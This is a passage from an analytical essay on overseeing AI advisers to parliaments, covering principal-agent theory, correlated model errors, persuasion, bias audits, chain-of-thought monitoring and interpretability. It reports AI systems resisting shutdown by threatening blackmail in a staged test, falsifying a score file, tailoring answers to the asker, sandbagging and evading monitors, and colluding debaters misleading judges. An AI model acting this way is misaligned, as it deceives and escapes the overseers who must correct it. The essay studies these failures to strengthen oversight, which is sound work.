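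Correlation would weaken the fifty observers in the same way. Under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial), a correlation of 0.39 between them cuts the chance that anyone notices the error from 92% to about 26%. Most errors then go unnoticed, while many observers notice the same few.

One good reply is that a shared model may detect errors much better than the people who use it. If it detects 40% of errors, fifty people who rely on it will catch more than any one of them would alone, though far fewer than fifty people who each independently notice 5%. The correlation among accurate models may also overstate the problem, because the questions that good models still get wrong may be ambiguous or have faulty answer keys.

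Using a variety of models also helps in some settings. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven models discuss a debate before giving a final answer. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the panel mixed models from several companies. When all seven were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, though that change could be due to chance.

Even a few independent observers are valuable. If forty of the fifty economists rely on one model and ten do not, the chance of catching the error is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%, compared with 5% if all fifty rely on it. A parliament could therefore gain more by paying ten economists to work without AI than by subscribing to ten more models. But this calculation assumes that each economist working without AI still has a 5% chance of noticing the error. If the adviser is far more capable than any economist, unaided people may be unable to notice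 its mistakes, in which case adding more independent economists would not help. We know from present systems that models share errors, but we cannot learn from them how easily people would notice a superhuman adviser's errors.

### Wishes that the adviser helped to form

In the formal models, an adviser's bias is the difference between what he wants and what the principal wants. An adviser who can change what the principal wants can therefore remove the bias without changing his own aims.

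In the earlier example, the adviser always wants a pollution limit 0.1 stricter than the committee does. If the committee lets him decide, its expected loss is 0.010, and its best protection is a ceiling of 0.9. Suppose he persuades the members to care a little more about clean air, so that they too want a limit 0.1 stricter than before. His bias and the committee's loss are now zero, and the committee has no reason to impose a ceiling. But by the committee's original standard, the loss is still 0.010. Hearings and audits would find nothing wrong, because the members would be satisfied with what he did.

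AI systems can already persuade people well. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is stronger evidence of persuasion than a changed answer on a questionnaire.

An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), helps explain how. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive, whereas tailoring messages to the individual did little. The more persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made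 them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

This evidence does not show that an AI adviser could fundamentally change a legislator's values. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, and the participants were members of the public with little at stake. A legislator has a party, constituents, and a record of public statements that she would have to explain away if she changed her views. She also hears from opponents, who can use persuasive systems of their own. But she may consult an adviser every day for years, and no experiment has lasted that long.

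It is also unclear what would count as a failure of control. People seek advice because it may change their minds, and a legislator who comes to favour a stricter limit after learning how many deaths it would prevent is still in control. Agencies have influenced what politicians want too, as the Post Office did by building public support for its own programmes.

A parliament could at least detect changes in its members' preferences. Before a briefing, members could write down how much extra cost to industry they would accept to prevent a hundred deaths. Because the question already specifies the costs and the deaths, new information about the effects of the limit would not explain a change in their answers after the briefing. The parliament could also brief a randomly chosen half of the members a week later than the rest and compare the two groups' answers in the meantime. This would measure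 the adviser's influence without requiring anyone to understand its arguments, although it would not show whether the influence was improper.

### An agent that drafted its own powers

Robert Moses, who built many of New York's parks, bridges and motorways, shows what an agent can do if it writes its own rules. According to Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), Moses was an unusually skilled drafter of bills. In 1924 he wrote the law that set up a parks commission on Long Island, which he went on to run. The law let the commission acquire land by "appropriation", as defined in an old conservation law. Few legislators looked up the definition, which allowed an official to take private land by walking onto it and telling the owner that it now belonged to the state.

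His work on the Triborough Bridge Authority had larger effects. The authority collected tolls to repay its bonds and was supposed to close once they were repaid. Moses drafted amendments that let it issue new bonds to pay off the old ones, so it never needed to close. The authority could also write its powers into its contracts with bondholders. Because the US Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts, the legislature could no longer simply take back the powers it had granted.

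Moses controlled the authority for more than thirty years, under governors and mayors who often wanted him gone. In 1968 Governor Nelson Rockefeller merged it into a larger transport agency. Chase Manhattan, the bank that represented the bondholders, sued to stop the merger and then settled. Its president was the governor's brother David, and few principals have a connection like that.

Moses only needed to read more carefully than the legislators, not to be far more intelligent. Anyone who had followed the reference to the conservation law could have caught him. This supports the usual reply that a parliament should have someone else read what the agent drafts. It could also refuse to let an adviser draft anything about itself, and avoid contracts it could not later cancel.

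A separate reader may not be enough if the drafter is much more capable than the reader. A bill with 200 clauses contains 19,900 pairs of clauses and about 1.3 million groups of three. A drafter who could foresee how they all interact would not need a hidden definition, because each clause could be sensible on its own and the harm could come from the combination. Another AI system might find the harmful combinations, but legislators would then depend on that system being as capable as the drafter and not sharing its aims.

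No one has shown an AI system planting such a combination in a law. A more immediate and ordinary risk is that a busy parliamentary official asks the adviser to draft the next contract for its own services, and nobody reads the draft as carefully as Moses would have.

### Sanctions that miss or come late

According to accounts that emphasize sanctions, agencies obey partly because officials can lose money, powers or their jobs. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that such methods will work on AI systems. He considers incentives, monitoring and enforcement, mainly for systems that carry out tasks for users, such as booking travel or running an online shop.

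Like Lucau and Voicu, Kolt doubts that an AI system has any self-interest for incentives to work on. Developers could perhaps build a system that valued money, but its interests might then conflict with those of the people it worked for, which is the problem incentives are meant to solve. Kolt also points out that many AI agents' failures come from a lack of competence. Incentives would not help a customer-service system that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case. This second objection should matter less as systems improve, because a far more capable adviser would make fewer honest mistakes, and a larger share of its remaining errors would reflect its aims.

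Monitoring becomes harder because AI systems work fast and in many places at once. Suppose a tax office finds a fault 30 days after it appears. An official who answers 20 questions a day would have given 600 answers by then, while a system that answers 10,000 a day would have given 300,000. Kolt thinks other AI systems may have to do much of the monitoring, but they could fail in the same ways, and people might become less vigilant because they trust those systems.

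Enforcement has similar problems. A fine or a prison sentence would not deter a system that does not value money or freedom. Switching the system off may be very expensive if an institution depends on it, and a capable system might resist. Training it to value its freedom, so that punishment deters it, would also give it a reason to resist.

Kolt therefore wants the law to work partly through liability, which gives the companies that build and deploy AI systems a reason to prevent harm. Liability works best when a court can identify the harm and trace it to the system. A court could do this for a fabricated tax rule that costs a business £1 million, but probably not for a slight bias in a year of briefings.

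The objection about punishment also leaves out a developer's ability to retrain a model, or go back to an earlier version within hours. For a known fault, that is better than deterrence. But deterrence also discourages faults that nobody has found yet, because an official who fears being caught may behave well even when no one is looking. Retraining can correct only faults that someone has noticed, so it depends on the first two premises.

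Speed matters less for advice than for action. A faulty system that moves money can do harm before anyone reacts, while a faulty briefing does none until people act on it, and a waiting period before the vote can delay that action.

### Does agency theory predict disaster?

Even if all these premises can fail, the economic theory of principals and agents does not predict that much smarter agents will be disastrous, as the economist Robin Hanson has pointed out. He was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described two ways humanity might lose control. In one, AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins that gradually diverge from what people want. In the other, systems that seek influence spread until they can take over. Hanson took this as a claim that smarter agents would extract enormous agency rents, which are an agent's gains beyond the minimum needed to get it to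 do the work.

A standard example shows why economists expect such rents to be limited. Suppose a project succeeds 80% of the time if the agent works hard and 60% if it does not, and hard work costs the agent 10. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, and she cannot pay less than zero. She must offer a bonus of 50 for success so that the 20-percentage-point increase in the chance of earning it covers the cost of hard work. The agent's expected pay is then 40, which leaves a rent of 30 after that cost. If an idle agent succeeds 70% of the time instead, success reveals less about effort, so the bonus has to be 100 and the rent is 70.

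Rents therefore rise as the work gets harder to judge. But the principal can always decline to offer the bonus, or to hire anyone. If she understands the situation, she can lose much of what she hoped to gain from an agent, but she cannot end up worse off than if she had hired no one.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). Christiano told them that his scenario did not need unusually high rents. AI systems might earn ordinary rents and make people richer for a while, as China's rise has made Americans richer. The danger would come later, if AI systems used their accumulated wealth and influence in a conflict with humans. Agency models cover how much an agent earns, but not what it does with its earnings.

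Carlier and Davidson also considered a scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a very capable system achieves its assigned goal in a way its designers never imagined. In an example they cite from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and it finds a chemical reaction that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. Almost all agency models rule out this kind of accident because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, said that one could easily write a model in which it happened. He thought economists seldom bother because the conclusion follows immediately from the assumption.

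Economists have also written little about very large gaps. After an extensive search and conversations with several theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists have had little reason to write more, since their typical case of unequal ability is a sophisticated firm dealing with a naive customer or worker. Most models also assume that a court will enforce the contract, but a court might not be able to enforce it against an agent more powerful than the court.

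In a comment on the article, Hanson objected that it had misstated his view. He had said that people who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied should carry the burden of arguing for it, not that the literature was strong evidence against high rents. He added that critics can accuse any theory of depending on its assumptions. Real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, and if models without this feature failed to explain ordinary agency problems, economists would have had good reason to add it.

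Hanson is right that a gap in the literature is not evidence of danger. As one commenter noted, Carlier and Davidson did not describe how they had searched, so they may have missed relevant papers. But their main point still stands despite his reply. The reassuring result that a principal does no worse with an agent than without one holds only if she knows roughly what the agent might do. Whether overseers will know this is a factual question about AI systems, which the theory cannot answer because it assumes that they will.

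In British tests, GPT-6 Astra surprisingly simulated attacks that no one had requested, but the testers caught and counted them. We cannot tell from this whether testers would notice surprising behaviour in a much more capable system.

Competition among AI systems might also limit their rents, as Carlier and Davidson suggest, since copying a system is much easier than training another expert. A parliament could let several suppliers bid for its work. This would hold down the price and might reduce slack, but it would not remove a bias shared by all the suppliers' systems.

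### Beyond the gaps that anyone has measured

Every result above comes from capability gaps that researchers could arrange, either between two models or between a model and ordinary people. Nobody has data on a far more capable adviser, so predictions about one extrapolate from these results and could be wrong in either direction.

It may be too pessimistic for some tasks, because extra ability eventually stops helping. Engels and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then moving the total to 6, 11 and 16. A child who goes first and has learned those numbers will beat any opponent, however intelligent. Similarly, intelligence doesn't help an adviser predict a fair die. If a parliament rolls one to choose which briefings to audit, the adviser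 can't predict the choice, as long as it cannot tamper with the roll or see the result.

The extrapolation may be too optimistic for other tasks. The fitted lines assume that ability at each game keeps changing at a steady rate, but a system might discover a method of deception that no tested model has used. Overseers would then do much worse than the lines predict. Debate could fail in a similar way, because it relies on the two debaters exposing each other's errors, and sufficiently capable debaters might instead cooperate to mislead the judge.

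Persuasion is the hardest case to predict. There may be a limit to how much words can influence a person, and the best systems may already be near it or still far from it. Experiments can compare today's systems with the best human persuaders, but no group of people persuades well enough to show what a much better persuader could do.

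## Where AI advisers are easier to examine than officials

A committee can ask an AI adviser the same question thousands of times with one fact changed, which it cannot do with an official. The company can keep the exact version that gave a piece of advice, along with a full record of what it read and wrote, and can retrain it if the advice was bad.

An AI adviser also need not have a career or a budget to defend, unlike an official who has to say which of her programmes to cut. But a model may still act as if it had something to lose. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged test in which earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to blackmail an executive who planned to shut them down.

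### Changing one fact

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for details that affect a model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasons. A language model first reads a few sample cases and suggests details that might matter, such as a loan applicant's religion. Software then writes two versions of each case that differ only in that detail, and the model under test decides both. If the detail has no effect, some decisions will still differ by chance, but about equally often in each direction, so a lopsided split shows that the detail affects the model's decisions.

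Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed only in religion, it treated the same debt as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Most of the effects were about this small, and the 95% confidence intervals for a third of the reported biases include zero, so some may be due to chance.

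Arcuschin and colleagues compared the model's answers with one another, so they did not have to know which applicants deserved a loan. The method should therefore work on a model far more capable than its examiners, provided the model does not recognise the test.

### Testing for party bias

Suppose a parliament's research office takes 1,000 little-known draft bills and asks its AI adviser whether a committee should advance each one on its merits. The office asks about each bill twice, once naming a sponsor from the governing party and once naming a sponsor from the opposition. The adviser gives the same recommendation both times for 940 bills. Of the other 60, it supports 42 only when the sponsor is from the governing party and 18 only when the sponsor is from the opposition.

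If party made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. The office can conclude that the sponsor's party changes some recommendations, by a net 2.4 percentage points, even if no briefing mentions it. Detecting a bias of half a percentage point would take roughly 9,000 bills, but a model could read that many in a few days. In the earlier example, detecting a 1% bias in monthly revenue forecasts took eight years.

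The test would not show whether any recommendation was right, and it would miss a bias against the policies that one party favours. An adviser that opposed every tax cut would pass, because it would oppose each one under either sponsor, even if most tax cuts came from the same party. Opposite biases could cancel out if, for example, the adviser favoured the government on taxes and the opposition on schools, so the office should examine each subject separately. Changing the sponsor could also change a briefing's emphasis without changing its yes-or-no recommendation. The office could check for this by counting the arguments on each side of the paired briefings.

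The result also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time when asked to describe the person behind an ordinary test prompt.

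A research office that tests an AI adviser may learn only how the adviser answers research offices. The office could instead send each pair of bills three times, as if from a member of each party and then with no asker identified, for a total of 6,000 questions. If the answers differed by asker, the parliament would learn that its members were getting different advice about the same bills.

A political questionnaire is a poor substitute for testing models on bills. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models took consistent positions in opinion surveys but sided sometimes with one party and sometimes with the other when voting on congressional bills, whose text rarely makes clear which side is conservative.

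### Replaying old advice

Suppose a parliament discovers in 2029 that a 2027 briefing left out the best tax option. An official who wrote the briefing may have retired or forgotten why the option was left out. If an AI model wrote it, staff can run the briefing again, provided the company has kept the model and the parliament has kept the documents. They can also remove one lobby group's submission and see whether the missing option appears. They would need to run each version several times because a model's answers vary.

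Correcting an AI adviser can also affect more decisions than correcting an official. Caputo points out that overturning one biased official's decision on appeal does little to improve the thousands of decisions other officials make, whereas a court-ordered correction to a shared AI system improves every later case. A bad correction would affect just as many cases.

### The reasons that courts accept

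Even a successful replay shows only what changed the advice. A legislature may also want to know whether the reasons given in the briefing were the real ones. Courts have long tried to establish the same thing about the reasons agencies give.

US courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, a rule that comes from *SEC v. Chenery*. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation, citing earlier court rulings. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order, and refused to uphold it on grounds the commission had not relied on. The commission then reached the same result for different reasons, and the Court upheld the new decision in 1947.

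*Chenery* requires an agency to commit to a reason but does not ensure that the reason is sincere. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the next census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails and testimony showed that he had wanted the question long before, and that his department had prompted the Justice Department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court thought the evidence could support adding the question, but it held 5–4 that Ross's explanation "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. The government then dropped the question.

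Courts rarely investigate whether an official's stated reasons were her real ones, and they usually require strong signs of bad faith before doing so. Caputo adds that even an honest official may not know her own reasons, since psychologists have found that people often misreport what influenced their judgments.

### Reasons that a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads this reasoning for signs of trouble. A chain of thought is faithful if the factors it gives are the ones that produced the answer.

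In a common test, researchers add a hint to an exam question, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the note. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned using such hints only 1–20% of the time. It also cites 2026 tests of 12 open-weight models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on model size. The wide range suggests that a parliament should test the particular model it uses. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect.

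How far a committee can trust an AI adviser's written reasoning also depends on the task. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to reflect how a model reached its answer when the model needs that reasoning to do the task, but a model may also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. A committee could therefore reasonably put more trust in a long calculation of a tax's revenue than in a paragraph on why growth matters more than revenue.

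Reasoning can also be accurate but still omit something important. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how much the reasoning helps someone catch misbehaviour.

A committee can test an AI adviser's stated reason. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factor a model cited as decisive. If an adviser cites a £2 billion revenue loss as its decisive reason for opposing a tax cut, the committee can submit the same bill with an estimated loss of zero. If the adviser still opposes it, the lost revenue was not decisive, though it may have been one of several sufficient reasons. No court could have rerun the census decision without the Justice Department's request to see whether officials would have decided the same way.

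### The decline in Astra's monitorability

The newest models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

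OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It emphasised that most of the evidence about Astra's monitorability came from tests in which it had asked the model to evade monitors. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, OpenAI's technical safety report, as saying that monitorability also fell in the company's standard evaluations.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI treats this as evidence of better behaviour. It may well be, but a model could also receive fewer flags because it reveals less.

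According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Fortune (2026) reported a further worry about Astra's looped design, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so more of the work can happen without any text. The experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

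### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to develop ways of examining an AI adviser through its network's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), introduced a technique for reading concepts that a model is using but has not written down. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the technique finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word later, on average across 1,000 texts. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at any moment.

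The patterns affect the model's answers. The researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answered 8, and the pattern for "spider" appeared while it worked out the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

The technique has also exposed misconduct. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the score file instead. The pattern for "manipulation" appeared as the model typed the false figures. In the blackmail test, the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" appeared in another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before it had written anything. That model never attempted blackmail in the ordinary test, but it sometimes did after researchers suppressed the patterns linked to its suspicion. Examiners can therefore partly address the problem of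 models recognising tests by looking for this suspicion and suppressing it.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that such monitoring is sufficient. The method handles only concepts that a single vocabulary item can name, and people cannot interpret some of its readings. It may also miss well-practised behaviour. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside Claude, it identified a Spanish passage as French but continued it in fluent Spanish. A habit of stressing growth in tax briefings might be similarly automatic and leave no pattern to find. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's models, although a researcher at Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

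### Caputo's fourth settlement

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo proposes building such methods into the law. He argues that American government has been in a "capability-accountability trap" since Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways in 1887. New technology required more expert agencies, but courts, Congress and the public could not follow the experts' work, so legal checks focused on agencies' procedures and records instead. In his account, this produced three settlements, built around the railway commission, the Administrative Procedure Act and *Chevron*, and each made government more complicated.

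Under his fourth settlement, an agency that relied on an AI system would keep a "Model and System Dossier" as part of the record that courts review. The dossier would cover the system's purpose, data, measured error rates, tests for failure, changes and vendor restrictions, and the officials responsible for it.

If the model changed materially, the agency would have to update the dossier, notify the public and explain the change. Suppose a system for disability claims used to rely on work history and now relies on medical evidence. Even if it approves the same share of claims, applicants need to know, because they should now send different documents. The agency would have to repeat full rulemaking only if the change effectively amended a rule.

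Finally, courts would practise "deference to audit". If an agency had tested and monitored its system and had it independently verified, judges would presume the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. Caputo would divide the auditing among agencies' own units, outside bodies such as the GAO, and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact.

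Caputo accepts that the plan could become one more layer of procedure. He says it succeeds only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what is overseen. That seems plausible for benefit claims, since one audit can cover millions of similar decisions, but less so for parliamentary briefings, which differ from bill to bill. Caputo also thinks AI should only clarify conflicts of value, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions, and not settle them. An audit could check whether a briefing had set out such a choice, but the auditors would need their own view of what a fair account looks like.

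### A second adviser for the overseers

Caputo also wants overseers to use AI themselves. Congressional staff could ask an AI system which assumptions drive an agency's cost estimate, which alternatives the agency considered and how it interpreted the statute. Judges could use AI in the same way to examine a long record. This would make Congress less dependent on outside complaints, though Caputo concedes that AI cannot make legislators want to conduct oversight.

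Suppose a pollution rule costs $5 billion now and will prevent 1,000 deaths in 20 years, and the agency values each life at $12 million. If the agency discounts future benefits by 3% a year, they are worth about $6.6 billion today and the rule passes a cost-benefit test. At 7% they are worth about $3.1 billion and it fails. An AI system could find the discount rate in a 2,000-page record and report that the conclusion depends on it. Legislators could then argue about how much future lives should count, which is theirs to decide, and anyone could check the arithmetic.

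One objection to AI review is that overseers would depend on a second adviser with the same problems as the first. Caputo acknowledges that AI overseers may bring their own errors and biases, but replies that checking work generally takes less effort than producing it, that the alternative to AI review is often no review, and that auditors can test the overseeing system against outcomes.

How much the objection matters depends on what the second system reports. If it points to the discount rate on page 1,140, staff can look there, but to check a report that nothing else in the record matters, they would have to read all 2,000 pages. The tool is therefore safest when it supplements what staff already read rather than replacing it. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so an agency's system and Congress's system may overlook the same assumption. Congress should at least run its own tool,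 perhaps through the GAO, because an agency could design one that played down the costs of its proposals.

### Who holds the weights and logs

Many of these advantages require access to the logs of the model's use and to its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour). For a commercial system, mainly the supplier has that access.

| What an examiner wants to do | What it requires | Who usually has it |
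|---|---|---|
| Change one fact and compare answers | Many queries to the version in use, with its standing instructions | Any customer whose contract allows it |
| Rerun an old briefing | The old version and everything it was given | The supplier has the model; the customer may have the documents |
| Read the chain of thought | The full text, since customers often see only a summary | The supplier |
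| Look for unspoken concepts | The weights and the model's internal activity | The supplier, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Retrain the model | The weights and suitable training data | The supplier, or anyone with the resources if the weights are public |

A legislature could get the first kind of access by contract. The contract should let it send test questions through ordinary accounts, so that they look like members' real questions. It could also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, and to keep for, say, ten years every version used for a briefing.

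Full reasoning and internal activity are harder to get because suppliers regard them as trade secrets. Caputo proposes writing audit rights into contracts and, in court, letting judges and challengers' experts see confidential material under a protective order. He argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions that affect people's rights. A parliament could send its own experts to examine a model on the supplier's premises, though the experts would have to trust that members were using the same model. The parliament could run and examine an open-weight model itself, but it might have to accept a less capable adviser.

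Logs also carry a risk for legislators. A complete record would show which members asked how to defeat a bill, or what concessions they were willing to make. A finance ministry that held this record could read the opposition's plans. An independent office, such as the parliament's auditor, should therefore keep the logs and release only what an investigation needs. The auditor could also use them to examine the people who use the system, since, as Caputo suggests, an official who approves recommendations faster than anyone could read them is not reviewing them.
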